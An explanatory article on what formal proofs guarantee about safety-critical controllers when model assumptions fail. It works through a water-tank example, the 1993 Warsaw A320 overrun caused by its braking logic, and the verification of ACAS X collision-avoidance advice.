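# What formal verification guarantees about safety-critical controllers in conditions their designers did not foresee

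## What a proof about a controller says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, to show that a design meets a precisely written requirement. Engineers use it on software that flies aircraft, paces hearts, doses drugs and drives cars, where a mistake can kill. A proof covers every situation that a mathematical model of the machine allows. *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) points out that there are uncountably many of these, while testing can try only finitely many. But the people who write the models leave things out, and some of those things later happen.

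### The controller and what surrounds it

The controller is the software or logic that reads sensors and decides what a machine does next. The plant is the physical thing under control, such as an aircraft, a heart or a car. The environment is everything outside those two that affects the outcome. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan's *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* gives atmospheric turbulence, a driver's behaviour and a patient's meals as examples. The specification is the precise statement of what the controller must do or never do. Engineers usually have to analyse the controller and plant together as a closed loop, in which each responds to the other. For instance, whether an insulin dose is safe depends on what the patient's blood sugar does afterwards.

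*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) explains its method using a water tank, and the version here uses round numbers. The tank holds 100 litres, and the specification is that it never overflows. A controller reads the level at least every 10 seconds and sets an inlet valve. Its rule limits the inflow to at most (100 − level)/10 litres a second, so at 90 litres the limit is 1 litre a second.

To prove this, suppose the level at some check is L litres, where L is at most 100. At most 10 seconds pass before the next check, at an inflow of at most (100 − L)/10 litres a second, so the valve lets in at most 10 × (100 − L)/10 = 100 − L litres. The level is then at most L + (100 − L) = 100. For example, from 90 litres, 10 seconds at 1 litre a second brings the level to exactly 100, at which point the rule shuts the valve. The argument holds for any L up to 100, so it applies again at the next check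 and at every check after that. It also covers a controller that fills at half the permitted rate, or one that checks more often.

### Three kinds of proof

The tank argument is a small example of theorem proving. Someone finds an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step of the system can break. Here, the invariant is that the level is at most 100. A program called a theorem prover then checks each line of the argument. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X among the designs that the theorem prover KeYmaera X has helped verify. The human share of the work varies. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) reports that an earlier version of the prover did 85% of the steps automatically in a proof that a ground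 robot keeps clear of obstacles.

Model checking needs less ingenuity. A program examines every state of a finite model and either finds no violation or returns a counterexample, a specific situation that violates the specification. A water level can take infinitely many values, so engineers first cut its range into bands and treat each band as one state. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the model, which limits the method to fairly small systems or fairly crude models.

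The third approach is to compute the reachable set, which is every state the system could be in at a given time. Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, likens this to running every possible simulation at once. For example, if a tank starts at 90 litres and the inflow can take any value between 0 and 1 litre a second, the level after 10 seconds is between 90 and 100 litres. For most physical systems nobody can compute the set exactly, so the software computes a larger set that is certain to contain it, which *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) treats as unavoidable. If the larger set contains no dangerous state, neither does the real one, but if it does contain one, the result is inconclusive.

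All of these methods start from a model. Samari and colleagues observe that researchers developing them have typically assumed an accurate model exists, but in practice models are often missing, too simple, or too complex to use.

### From the model to the real tank

A model guarantee is a property that someone has proved of the mathematical model. An operational guarantee is the same property as a claim about the real system in its real surroundings. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the step from one to the other as a single line:

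(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". The model is m, which for the tank is the equation in which the level rises at exactly the rate the controller sets. The data that went into the design is x, such as the calibration record of the level sensor or, in a learned system, the training set. Ĝ is the model guarantee. The real system is w, the environment it meets in operation is e, and G is the operational guarantee. The assumptions A are claims about how the real system and its environment match the model and its data, so u combines w, e, m and x. If the model with its design data satisfies the model guarantee, and the assumptions hold of both model and world, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee.

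For the tank, A includes at least these conditions: water enters only through the valve, the valve delivers what the controller commands, the sensor reads correctly, and no more than 10 seconds pass between checks.

Now suppose someone has left a hose running into the tank at 0.2 litres a second. At 90 litres the controller permits 1 litre a second, as before. Over the next ten seconds the tank receives 12 litres, which brings the total to 102, two more than it can hold. The theorem is still true and its proof is still correct, but the second condition in the formula is now false, and an "if … then" statement guarantees nothing about its conclusion when one of its conditions is false. Mitsch and Platzer write that "all bets are off" once the real system departs from the model.

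Even so, the tank might not overflow. If the controller had chosen half the permitted inflow, the same hose would have raised the level only to 97. Li and colleagues define an assumption as a necessary condition for a guarantee. The proof needs the assumption, but the tank can stay below its limit even when the assumption is false. A tank with a hose in it can run for years without spilling if the controller usually chooses a low inflow, so those years would be poor evidence that the assumption was true.

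### Disturbances of a known kind, and events nobody wrote down

The designers can fix this by including the hose in the model. Suppose they allow for an extra inflow of 0 to 0.2 litres a second. The controller's limit becomes (100 − level)/10 − 0.2, which at 90 litres is 0.8 litres a second. In the worst case the tank receives 10 × (0.8 + 0.2) = 10 litres, so the level rises to 100 litres and no higher. The proof works as before for any extra inflow within that range, including one that varies from moment to moment.

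With the wider guarantee, the tank fills more slowly and needs a drain, which the first proof did not require. Above 98 litres the new limit is negative, so the controller has to let water out. Mitsch and Platzer's tank has a drain. Better software could not replace it, because a hose that never stops will fill any tank without one.

Proofs generally handle uncertainty by assuming limits on it in advance. In Maler's account, the designer fixes the set of values a disturbance may take, without assigning probabilities, and the proof covers every value in that set. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan give the example of a thermostat that must keep a house from falling below 10°C while the weather outside behaves "reasonably", which they define as staying between −20 and 50°C and changing by no more than 5°C an hour. A cold front could plausibly lower the temperature by 8°C in an hour, and the proof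 would not cover that case.

A proof can assume a sensible bound on one disturbance and still not cover another that has a similar effect. Mitsch and Platzer extend their tank model to allow for a sensor error, a slow clock and a disturbed flow, which they model as a multiple of the commanded flow. With a multiple of 1.2 and neither of the other errors, the flow limit at 90 litres is 10/(1.2 × 10), or about 0.83 litres a second. That limit protects against a valve that lets in a fifth too much, but not against the hose, which adds 0.2 litres a second whatever the valve is doing and brings the total to about 100.3 litres. Because both faults let in a little too much water, a reader could easily think the proof covers both.

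So a proof can deal with a disturbance of unknown size, as long as somebody has named the kind and put a limit on it. The model has no term to limit for a kind of event that nobody wrote down, such as a maintenance crew leaving a sack of sand in the tank so that 100 litres no longer fit. Designers can't solve this by allowing for everything. Mitsch and Platzer note that safety guarantees are impossible if reality may lie arbitrarily far from the model. In the tank example, no valve or drain can cope with unlimited inflow. Designers can, however, add a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the proof's assumptions still hold.

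### Four gaps

The hose example involves a false assumption about the environment. This is what people usually mean by unforeseen conditions, but there are three other ways a machine can be unsafe despite a correct proof.

The model may omit part of the loop. The simple tank model has no sensor, so the controller always has the true level. If the real float reads 2 litres low, it will show 90 when the tank holds 92, and the controller will permit 1 litre a second. Ten seconds later the tank will hold 102 litres, even without a hose. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan note that methods based on reachable sets commonly assume that the system's whole state is observable, which is the same omission on a larger scale. *Computational Logic* (2017) compares such models to the frictionless surfaces of school physics, and warns that proofs about a model that is too unrealistic will miss some kinds of failure.

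The implementation or the hardware may depart from the model. The proof assumes at most 10 seconds between checks, so if a busy processor delays a check to 12 seconds, the tank again holds 102 litres. Rounding errors in the controller's arithmetic and physical damage are also departures from the model. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) notes that chips behave according to their logic only within their design limits and away from strong electromagnetic radiation. Proving the code correct helps with only part of this gap. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) stresses that even provably correct software relies on the model's assumptions about the physical effects of actuators, the valves and motors that carry out commands.

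Finally, the specification may omit what people wanted. A controller that never opens the tank's inlet valve satisfies "the tank never overflows". If the tank feeds a sprinkler system, the sprinklers could have no water during a fire, and the proof would still hold. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* describes a milder form of this problem as a trade-off in robotics, where a system can be so restricted for safety that nobody can use it.

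Better modelling does not fix a bad specification, so engineers separate verification from validation. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification describes the right behaviour. (Mitsch and Platzer instead use "validation" for checking a model against the real system.) The computer scientist Avra Cohn, quoted in *Theorem Proving and Algebra*, described verification as a relation between two abstractions, one of the device and one of the designers' intentions. Deciding whether the second abstraction captures those intentions takes judgement, trials and argument with the people who will use the machine. *Computational Logic* calls it a misconception that proof removes the need for testing.

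The boundaries between the gaps are not sharp. The hose, for example, could also be described as plumbing that the model left out. When analyzing an accident, it helps to ask whether preventing it would have required changing the list of conditions, the model, the machine or the requirement.

### What researchers write down

Li and colleagues examined which assumptions researchers state in 104 papers, published between 2014 and 2024, on systems that combine software with physical machinery. Of these papers, 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on safeguards during operation. They yielded 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Working by hand, the team first picked out passages that state a guarantee or a condition for one, using cues such as "assume", "given" and "provided that". They then labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags, revising the tags until they fitted new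 papers easily, and grouped the tags into four broad categories. They coded 10 to 20% of the material a second time to check consistency.

Because an assumption can carry several tags, the shares are of 637 tags and not of the 423 assumptions.

| Subject of the assumption | Share of tags |
|---|---|
| Modelling: how the model simplifies the system, how well it fits, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
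| External constraints, in total | 19.0% |
| of which fixed tools and prior data, such as simulators and maps | 10.0% |
| of which the environment and other agents | 7.1% |
| of which human behaviour and faults together (by subtraction) | about 1.9% |
| Physical: dynamics, actuators, starting state, timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Assumptions about the mathematics outnumber assumptions about the surroundings by more than seven to one. Safety is the most common guarantee, at 27% of the guarantee tags, but Li and colleagues find that papers claiming safety seldom state what they require of sensing and perception. Many safety claims also hold only if the system starts in certain states, just as the tank proof holds only if the tank is not already overfull.

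The survey left out research on human-machine interaction, so the tiny share for human behaviour partly reflects the choice of papers. The survey notes that its broadest tag, for the way a model abstracts from the system, may include assumptions that belonged under sensing or perception. It also selected papers with explicit guarantees, which favours modelling, and it notes that an omission in a paper may be due to page limits and need not exist in a deployed product. It excluded assumptions too vague to be false, such as "the environment behaves reasonably", and this exclusion matters especially for unforeseen conditions.

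Counting the stated assumptions leaves out the unstated ones and doesn't show how often either kind fails. Evidence of failure comes from recalls and accident investigations. Fu, Guo and colleagues attribute several American medical device recalls to unstated assumptions about the physical environment (*Modeling and Integrating Physical Environment Assumptions in Medical Cyber-Physical System Design*).

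## The Airbus A320 landing logic at Warsaw in 1993

On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw. Two of the 70 people on board died. For nine seconds after the first wheels touched, the aircraft's computers blocked two of its braking devices because the sensors did not show that it had landed. The computers followed their rules, but the rules relied on an assumption about wheels and runways that was false that day.

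### The landing

The tower reported a wind of 25 km/h from 160 degrees, partly a headwind on a runway pointing towards 113 degrees, according to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). The crew also heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change of wind along the flight path. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add up to 20 knots to their approach speed in wind shear (a knot is 1.85 km/h), and this crew did. A cold front was crossing the airport. By touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the landing limit of 10, and heavy rain had left a few millimetres of water on the runway.

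At 50 feet the aircraft was flying at 159 knots, 29 above the reference speed for its weight, and the tailwind raised its ground speed to 172 knots. The pilot was banking slightly to the right against the crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first.

| Seconds after first touch | Metres from start of runway | Ground speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | 170 | Right main wheels touch |
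| 3 | 1,028 | 164 | Nose wheel touches |
| 4 | 1,112 | 164 | Pilot selects full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 | 154 | Sensor registers weight on the left main leg |
| 11 | 1,680 | 148 | Spoilers fully open |
| about 13 | 1,830 | 136 | Wheel brakes begin to work |
| 14 | 1,900 | 132 | Reverse thrust reaches its full setting |
| 31 | 2,800 | 72 | Aircraft leaves the runway |
| 34 | 2,890 | | Aircraft hits an embankment |

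The pilot tried the wheel brakes soon after the first touch, felt no braking, and asked the training captain in the right-hand seat to help. The aircraft covered 755 metres, more than a quarter of the runway, in the first nine seconds after that touch. When it hit an embankment, its fuel tanks broke open and it caught fire. The impact killed the training captain, and one passenger died of carbon monoxide poisoning in the burning cabin. Another 51 people were seriously injured.

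### The braking rules

Spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engine exhaust forwards. The Main Commission gives these conditions for the spoilers, the reversers and the wheel brakes:

- **Spoilers** open, once the crew has selected them, if the shock absorbers on both main legs are compressed or if the wheels on both main legs are turning faster than 72 knots. It takes a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress one shock absorber.
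- **Reversers** deploy, once the crew has selected them, only if both shock absorbers are compressed.
- **Wheel brakes** work once the wheels on both main legs are turning at more than 0.8 of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates.

The crew could not override the conditions on the spoilers and reversers. These conditions guard against deployment in the air, where spoilers would take away lift and reversers would push the aircraft backwards. The brake rule guards against locked wheels. The computer detects a skid by comparing wheel speed with aircraft speed, so it cannot distinguish a skidding wheel from one that has not yet spun up.

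Accounts of the spoiler rule differ. Clive Leyman, who had worked on the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace, modelled the accident in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996). In his version, one main wheel on the ground and a wheel speed of 72 knots are enough to open the spoilers. The pilots' manual had them opening at "MLG touch down" (main landing gear touchdown) but did not define touchdown. In Leyman's version, only the water on the runway prevented wheel speed from opening the spoilers while the left wheels were off the ground. In the Commission's version, wheel speed could not have opened them at that point even on a dry runway.

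### World, specification and requirement

Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives a way to locate the fault, which he developed with Pamela Zave. It uses "specification" more narrowly than the water-tank example did. "The tank never overflows" is for Jackson a requirement, R, because it concerns the water. A specification, S, mentions only what the computer shares with the world, such as the level reading and the valve command. Connecting the two takes a set of statements about how the world behaves whatever the software does. Jackson labels these E, for environment, and W, for world, is another common choice. The scheme is then:

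W, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by deduction, with no further knowledge of the world. For the tank, S is the valve rule and W includes the condition that water enters only through the valve. Jackson defines the environment as everything outside the computer, so it also includes the plant. His examples for an aircraft include the pilot, the atmosphere, the landing gear and the runways.

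Taking the Commission's version of the spoiler rule, and supposing that the crew has selected the spoilers, the three parts are:

- **W:** the aircraft is on the runway if and only if both shock absorbers are compressed or both sets of main wheels are turning above 72 knots.
- **S:** the computer opens the spoilers if and only if the sensors show both shock absorbers compressed or both sets of main wheels turning above 72 knots.
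- **R:** the spoilers open if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.

If the sensors read correctly, R follows from S by a single substitution, because W makes the condition in S equivalent to being on the runway.

At Warsaw, S held throughout. It required the spoilers to stay shut while the left leg carried too little weight and the wheels turned too slowly, and they stayed shut until the left shock absorber compressed, then opened. But W was false for those nine seconds, so R failed. The aircraft was on the runway, but its right wheels were aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water instead of spinning up).

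W consists of two claims, and only one of them failed. The false claim was that if the aircraft is on the ground, the sensors will show a landing. The converse, that if the sensors show a landing, the aircraft is on the ground, was still true. The logic relies on this second claim to keep the spoilers from opening in flight, so it did prevent the danger it was written for.

Leyman calculates that braking would have started about four seconds late even with the wings level and every wheel down. He estimates that when the nose wheel touched, at an airspeed of 149 knots, the lift was 49.5 tonnes. That left only 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the 12.6 tonnes that two shock absorbers need. These estimates count against the objection that an aircraft balanced on one main leg is not yet "on the runway". If that objection held, W would be true and the fault would lie in a requirement that was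 too weak.

### What a proof would have covered

Neither the Commission nor Leyman mentions any formal verification of this logic. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin notes in *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System* (1995) that the development of flight-control software did not require a specific mathematical verification step.

A proof of the software against S would have shown that the spoilers open under exactly the listed conditions. This would have ruled out a coding error that opened them with only one leg loaded, but it would not have changed what happened at Warsaw, because the software already satisfied S.

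To prove R, the engineers would have had to write down W, because a theorem prover cannot derive "the aircraft is on the runway" from "both shock absorbers are compressed" without a premise that connects them. But a prover does not check whether its premises are true, so they could have entered the false W above and received a valid proof of R. Writing W down would have helped only if someone who understood landing gear had read it and asked about a fast landing on a flooded runway.

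They could also have tried to derive W from the physics. The load on the wheels is the aircraft's weight minus its lift. This aircraft weighed about 58.8 tonnes, so both shock absorbers can compress only if the lift is at most 58.8 − 2 × 6.3 = 46.2 tonnes. Leyman estimates 45.6 tonnes of lift at 143 knots and 49.5 at 149. By interpolation, the derivation fails above about 144 knots, even if the wheels share the load equally and none of it rests on the nose wheel. Unless the wheels spin up, the proof then needs an explicit assumption that the aircraft will have slowed below that speed by the time it needs its brakes. A reviewer could have compared that assumption, which concerns pilots and wind, with the pilots' manual.

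Ladkin's analysis gives some idea of what formal methods find in such a case. After the accident, he rewrote the braking description in the pilots' manual as diagrams of states and the actions that change them. The one omission this exposed for the spoilers was that the manual never explained how to disarm them, which had nothing to do with the accident. He then listed the variables in the description and identified those that stand for conditions in the outside world, so that "touchdown" became "sensed touchdown". This second step leads to W, but he already knew about the accident when he took it, so his paper is weak evidence that the designers would have found the problem beforehand.

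### The crew's speed and the wind report

The Commission named incorrect decisions and actions by the crew as the cause, and said that the aircraft's design and gaps in its manual had also affected what the crew did. It had good grounds for blaming the crew, because the cockpit display showed the tailwind, and the pilots discussed the change in the wind but did not act on it. They could still have abandoned the landing. The tower's wind report was out of date, but a newer one would not have helped much, because the weather office's 15:32 reading, issued less than two minutes before touchdown, still implied a headwind.

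Leyman calculated how far the aircraft would have run if one factor at a time had been different. In his model, the aircraft stops 3,160 metres from the start of the runway under the actual conditions.

| Single change | Stopping point (metres) |
|---|---|
| Braking starts with one main leg and the nose wheel down | 2,745 |
| Airspeed at 50 feet only 20 knots above the reference speed | 2,700 |
| No aquaplaning | 2,910 |
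| Tailwind at the 10-knot limit | 2,955 |

In Leyman's model, either different logic or a slower approach would have kept the aircraft on a 2,800-metre runway, though the different logic would have done so by only 55 metres. In his discussion, Leyman attributes a stop at 2,510 metres to the logic, but in his table that figure also assumes no aquaplaning. He estimated some of the aerodynamic values from experience, so a margin of 55 metres is not much to rely on. His model does reproduce, to within a few metres, the distance at which the real aircraft slowed to 70 knots.

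The aircraft's speed contributed to the accident partly through its effect on the landing logic, so the figures do not support blaming the speed instead of the logic. Leyman calculates that the aircraft would have stopped at 2,225 metres with both airspeed and tailwind at the limits in Lufthansa's manual. Much of the improvement comes from the extra weight on the wheels, which would have compressed both shock absorbers and started the braking at once.

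Leyman estimates that the logic works up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20 knots extra and Airbus's own manual allowed 15, leaving margins of 3 and 8 knots. Leyman considers 3 knots too little in gusty wind. In effect, W was true only below a certain speed, and the safeguard against exceeding that speed was a limit in an airline's manual. This crew exceeded both manuals' limits. A designer can reasonably refuse to cover every misuse, as Leyman has argued, but the Commission also found that Lufthansa's manual gave pilots no way to work out how much runway the permitted extra speed would use.

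Ladkin (1996) objects to looking for a single cause. He points out that the Commission left the embankment off its list of causes, although the Polish authorities were responsible for it. The Commission calculated that the aircraft, at its average rate of deceleration, would have stopped about 310 metres beyond the runway. If the ground there had been flat, the same false assumption might have damaged the aircraft without killing anyone.

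### What changed afterwards

The Commission asked Airbus to consider an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers, and asked for corrected landing distances in the operating manual. Leyman had heard informally of two changes that followed. The first was a temporary recommendation from Lufthansa to use less than full flap in extreme weather. Flaps extend from the wing to add lift at low speed, so with less flap more of the weight rests on the wheels at a given speed, but the aircraft has to approach faster. The second was new Airbus logic that removes part of the lift immediately on touchdown. Removing all of it would put weight on the wheels sooner, but the logic leaves enough lift for the crew to climb away if they abandon the landing.

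Engineers can also make W true by changing the hardware. Peter Mellor, a software safety specialist quoted by Ladkin, observed that reducing the load needed to close the switch on the landing gear would have had a similar effect to rewriting the software. Either change makes the condition easier to meet on the ground, but also easier to meet by mistake. If one main leg and the nose wheel are enough, as Leyman says they are on the later A330 and A340, the spoilers are more likely to open after the aircraft has bounced back into the air.

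An override would leave that judgement to the pilots. At Warsaw, they believed that both main legs were on the runway when only the right one was. Opening the spoilers would probably still have helped, by pushing the left leg down. But if pilots made the same mistake after a high bounce, opening the spoilers could drop the aircraft onto the runway.

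## ACAS X: proving when collision-avoidance advice is safe

The false assumption behind the Warsaw landing logic was discovered only after the accident. With ACAS X, researchers wrote down their assumptions while the design was still changing, and proved theorems from them. ACAS X warns airline pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them how to avoid it. America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leads its development as the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which dates from the 1970s. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), is the main account of the proofs.

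### The score table

ACAS X gives only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more". In an encounter with one other aircraft, it can issue any of 16 such advisories, or none. It is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (about 30 metres) vertically of each other. The other aircraft, called the intruder, must therefore stay out of a puck-shaped zone around the pilot's own aircraft.

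The designers did not write rules for choosing the advice. They built a Markov decision process, a model in which each state of an encounter leads to the next with a certain probability, depending on the advice. A near mid-air collision carries a large penalty and an advisory carries a small one. A computer then scores each advisory in each state by the average result of everything that could follow. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state, interpolates between the stored scores and picks the advisory with the highest one. (Researchers have also trained neural networks to replace the table and save memory.)

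For example, suppose that the penalty is 10,000 points for a near collision and 1 point for an advisory. If the chance of a near collision without an advisory is 1 in 100,000, the expected penalty for silence is 0.1 points, which is less than the 1 point for an advisory, so ACAS X stays silent. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected penalty for silence is 10 points. An advisory that cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000 has an expected penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 points, so ACAS X issues it.

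A high score therefore means that the advice does well on average across the behaviour the designers thought likely, but it does not guarantee the outcome of any particular encounter. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) notes that no system could prevent every collision, because two aircraft flying head-on at the same height may already be too close to avoid one. The paper's narrower aim is to identify the states in which a given advisory keeps the aircraft apart if the pilot follows it.

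### The safe region

The proof first reduces the geometry from three dimensions to two. If neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, the intruder's path relative to the pilot's aircraft is a straight line when seen from above. A side view along that line is then enough to tell whether the intruder enters the puck. If the line passes to one side of the pilot's aircraft, it crosses a narrower part of the puck. For example, a line that passes 300 feet to the side crosses a part that extends √(500² − 300²) = 400 feet each way instead of 500.

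The next step is to find the nominal trajectory, which is the path of a pilot who does the least that the advice allows. A pilot told to climb accelerates upwards at a quarter of g, or about 8 feet per second squared, until the aircraft reaches the advised rate, and then holds that rate. Let v be the present climb rate and V the advised one, both measured relative to the intruder, and let a be the acceleration. After t seconds the aircraft has gained this much height relative to the intruder:

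H(t) = vt + at²/2, until the climb rate reaches V

H(t) = Vt − (V − v)²/(2a), after that

Suppose that the intruder starts r feet ahead and h feet above, and that the aircraft close at u feet per second. The intruder is in the safe region for this advisory if, at every future time t:

|r − ut| > 500 or H(t) − h > 100

For the advice to be safe, the pilot's aircraft must be more than 100 feet above the intruder whenever the two are within 500 feet horizontally. Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height and the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, which is 25 feet per second. Once the pilot's aircraft reaches that rate, its height above the intruder, H(t), is 25t − 39 feet, which passes 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. The advice is safe if the intruder takes longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally.

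Jeannin and colleagues' first theorem is that no near mid-air collision occurs in the model as long as every advisory meets this condition when ACAS X issues it. The proof uses the safe region as its invariant. A pilot who climbs harder than the advice requires is above the nominal trajectory, and so further from an intruder that the aircraft is meant to pass over. Even if the pilot then does only the minimum required, the aircraft stays at or above that trajectory, so the intruder stays in the safe region. Checking the nominal trajectory therefore covers the infinitely many that the pilot might fly. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checked the proof, along with the mirror-image case for descents.

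A second model accounts for the pilot's reaction time. During the delay, the pilot may accelerate in the wrong direction, up to a set limit, and the nominal trajectory begins with this mistake. In the example above, a pilot who stays level for five seconds before climbing needs 10.6 seconds to get 100 feet above the intruder, instead of 5.6. A pilot who spends the five seconds accelerating downwards at half of g ends up 200 feet lower and sinking at 80 feet per second, and needs about 45 seconds in all.

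To compare these conditions with the table, the researchers needed a formula that a computer could evaluate billions of times without considering every future moment separately. They derived inequalities for the region's boundary by hand and proved that these inequalities match the original definition.

### Advice that a later advisory can correct

The first theorem requires advice that would stay safe if the pilot followed it forever. When the researchers presented their first results, ACAS X's designers objected that this condition was too strict. ACAS X tries to disturb pilots as little as possible, so it often starts with mild advice such as "do not climb", which may keep the aircraft apart for only a few seconds, and strengthens it only if the danger grows.

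Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a weaker condition. An advisory is *safeable* if it is already safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. Suppose the pilot is following advice to climb and the next advisory takes effect in a few seconds. By then the aircraft could be anywhere between the lowest and highest permitted paths. The researchers check whether the strongest available climb from the end of the lowest path would take the aircraft above the intruder, and whether the strongest available descent from the end of the highest path would take it below. If either manoeuvre works, and the two aircraft stay apart before it begins, the advice is safeable.

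This requires an upper limit on the pilot's response as well as a lower one, because an aircraft that is climbing too fast is harder to reverse into a descent. Typical upper limits are an acceleration of half of g and a climb rate of 10,000 feet a minute. The test is also stricter than necessary, because it fixes in advance whether the later advice will be to climb or descend, while ACAS X can choose based on where the aircraft has gone.

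### What the theorems assume

The proofs rest on these assumptions:

- The intruder flies straight, at a constant speed and a constant vertical rate. It does not react to the encounter.
- The pilot's own aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The pilot starts to comply within a set delay and with a minimum acceleration. The usual figures are 5 seconds and a quarter of g, or 3 seconds and a third of g for an advisory that strengthens an earlier one.
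- ACAS X knows the positions and velocities of both aircraft exactly.
- There is only one intruder.

Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight-line assumption on the grounds that most aircraft fly straight most of the time, so ACAS X should at least handle that case. This is a good reason to use the model for finding faults, since bad advice against a perfectly predictable intruder is clearly a fault, but a weaker reason to believe that advice which passes is safe in practice. An intruder's crew who have just seen another aircraft, or received an alert of their own, are unlikely to keep flying straight.

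### Checking 648 billion states

The table stores scores for about 648 billion combinations of distance, speed, direction, climb rate and previous advice. The researchers compared the table's choices with the proved conditions, which took about eight days on ten 48-core computers. They tried 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the condition and another available advisory would have passed.

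| | Strict condition (safe if followed for ever) | Safeable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 32 to 899 million |
| States where no available advice passes | 10.4 to 13.5 billion | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

For the strict condition, the 2016 comparison covered only the roughly 196 billion states in which ACAS X was previously giving no advice, so the counterexamples are about 8% of the states checked. The 2015 paper reports similar counts, 15.2 and 15.6 billion, but gives them as 2.3% and 2.4% of all 648 billion states.

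Many of these counterexamples are not real dangers. When the researchers ran encounters based on them through the full system, ACAS X resolved many by changing its advice later, which is why the safeable condition leaves far fewer. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so an advisory can fail them even when no collision is possible. The worst-case pilot may be unrealistic too. With a five-second delay, the number of safeable counterexamples for the same table rises from 32 million to 899 million as the limit on the pilot's stray acceleration goes from almost zero to half of g. The counts also don't measure how often pilots would meet these states, because each state counts once regardless of how rare it is.

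Some counterexamples did expose faults. In one from 2015, a "do not climb" advisory reduced the vertical separation at which two aircraft passed from about 1,000 feet to 67. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the designers began improving that part of the system. In a safeable counterexample, both aircraft were descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and descending faster. The table's advisory was to maintain the descent. The strongest descent that ACAS X could order later was 2,500 feet a minute, too slow to stay clear of an intruder descending at 3,000. An immediate order to climb would have avoided the near collision.

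Even if the comparison had found no counterexamples, it would have been a very thorough test and not a proof. Aircraft spend nearly all their time between the table's grid points, where ACAS X interpolates. Suppose "climb" scores 10 at one grid point and 0 at the next, "descend" scores 0 and then 10, and "do not climb" scores 6 at both. A check of the two grid points would examine only "climb" and "descend", the highest-scoring advice at each. Halfway between them, "climb" and "descend" both score 5 while "do not climb" still scores 6, so ACAS X would choose advice that the check had not examined.

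The 2015 paper suggests building the safe regions into ACAS X. The designers could give unsafe advice a prohibitive score, either when they compute the table or as a correction in flight. Or a separate program could check the final choice and replace it if it is unsafe, as in Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex. The in-flight correction and the final check would also protect states between the grid points, but only in encounters that fit the model. A prohibitive score in the table would apply only at the grid points, and interpolation could still produce unsafe advice between them.

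### One encounter with four outcomes

One published counterexample shows how much the safety of the advice depends on the intruder. Two aircraft are flying head-on, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second, so they pass in 20 seconds. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and ACAS X advises "do not climb".

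If both carry on, the pilot's aircraft climbs 660 feet in 20 seconds. The intruder sinks 500 feet, to 100 feet above the pilot's starting height, so they pass 560 feet apart vertically. If the pilot instead follows the advice to level off, at a quarter of g, the aircraft gains only another 68 feet and the intruder passes 32 feet above it, so the advice causes a near mid-air collision.

Now suppose the intruder levels off as soon as ACAS X issues the advice, and stays 600 feet above the pilot's starting height. A pilot who obeys passes more than 500 feet below the intruder, while one who ignores the advice and keeps climbing passes 60 feet above it, having crossed its height about two seconds earlier.

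| Vertical distance as the aircraft pass | Intruder keeps descending | Intruder levels off at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot keeps climbing | 560 feet | 60 feet |
| Pilot stops climbing, as advised | 32 feet | about 530 feet |

The theorem covers only the left-hand column. Under its assumptions, "do not climb" would be safe only if the intruder started at least 730 feet higher. "Climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more" is safe from the actual starting point, because even a pilot who slowed to exactly that rate would be 275 feet above the intruder when the two aircraft first came within 500 feet horizontally. But if the intruder levels off, that pilot is still below it and climbing towards it, so a correct proof would have certified advice that leads to a near collision.

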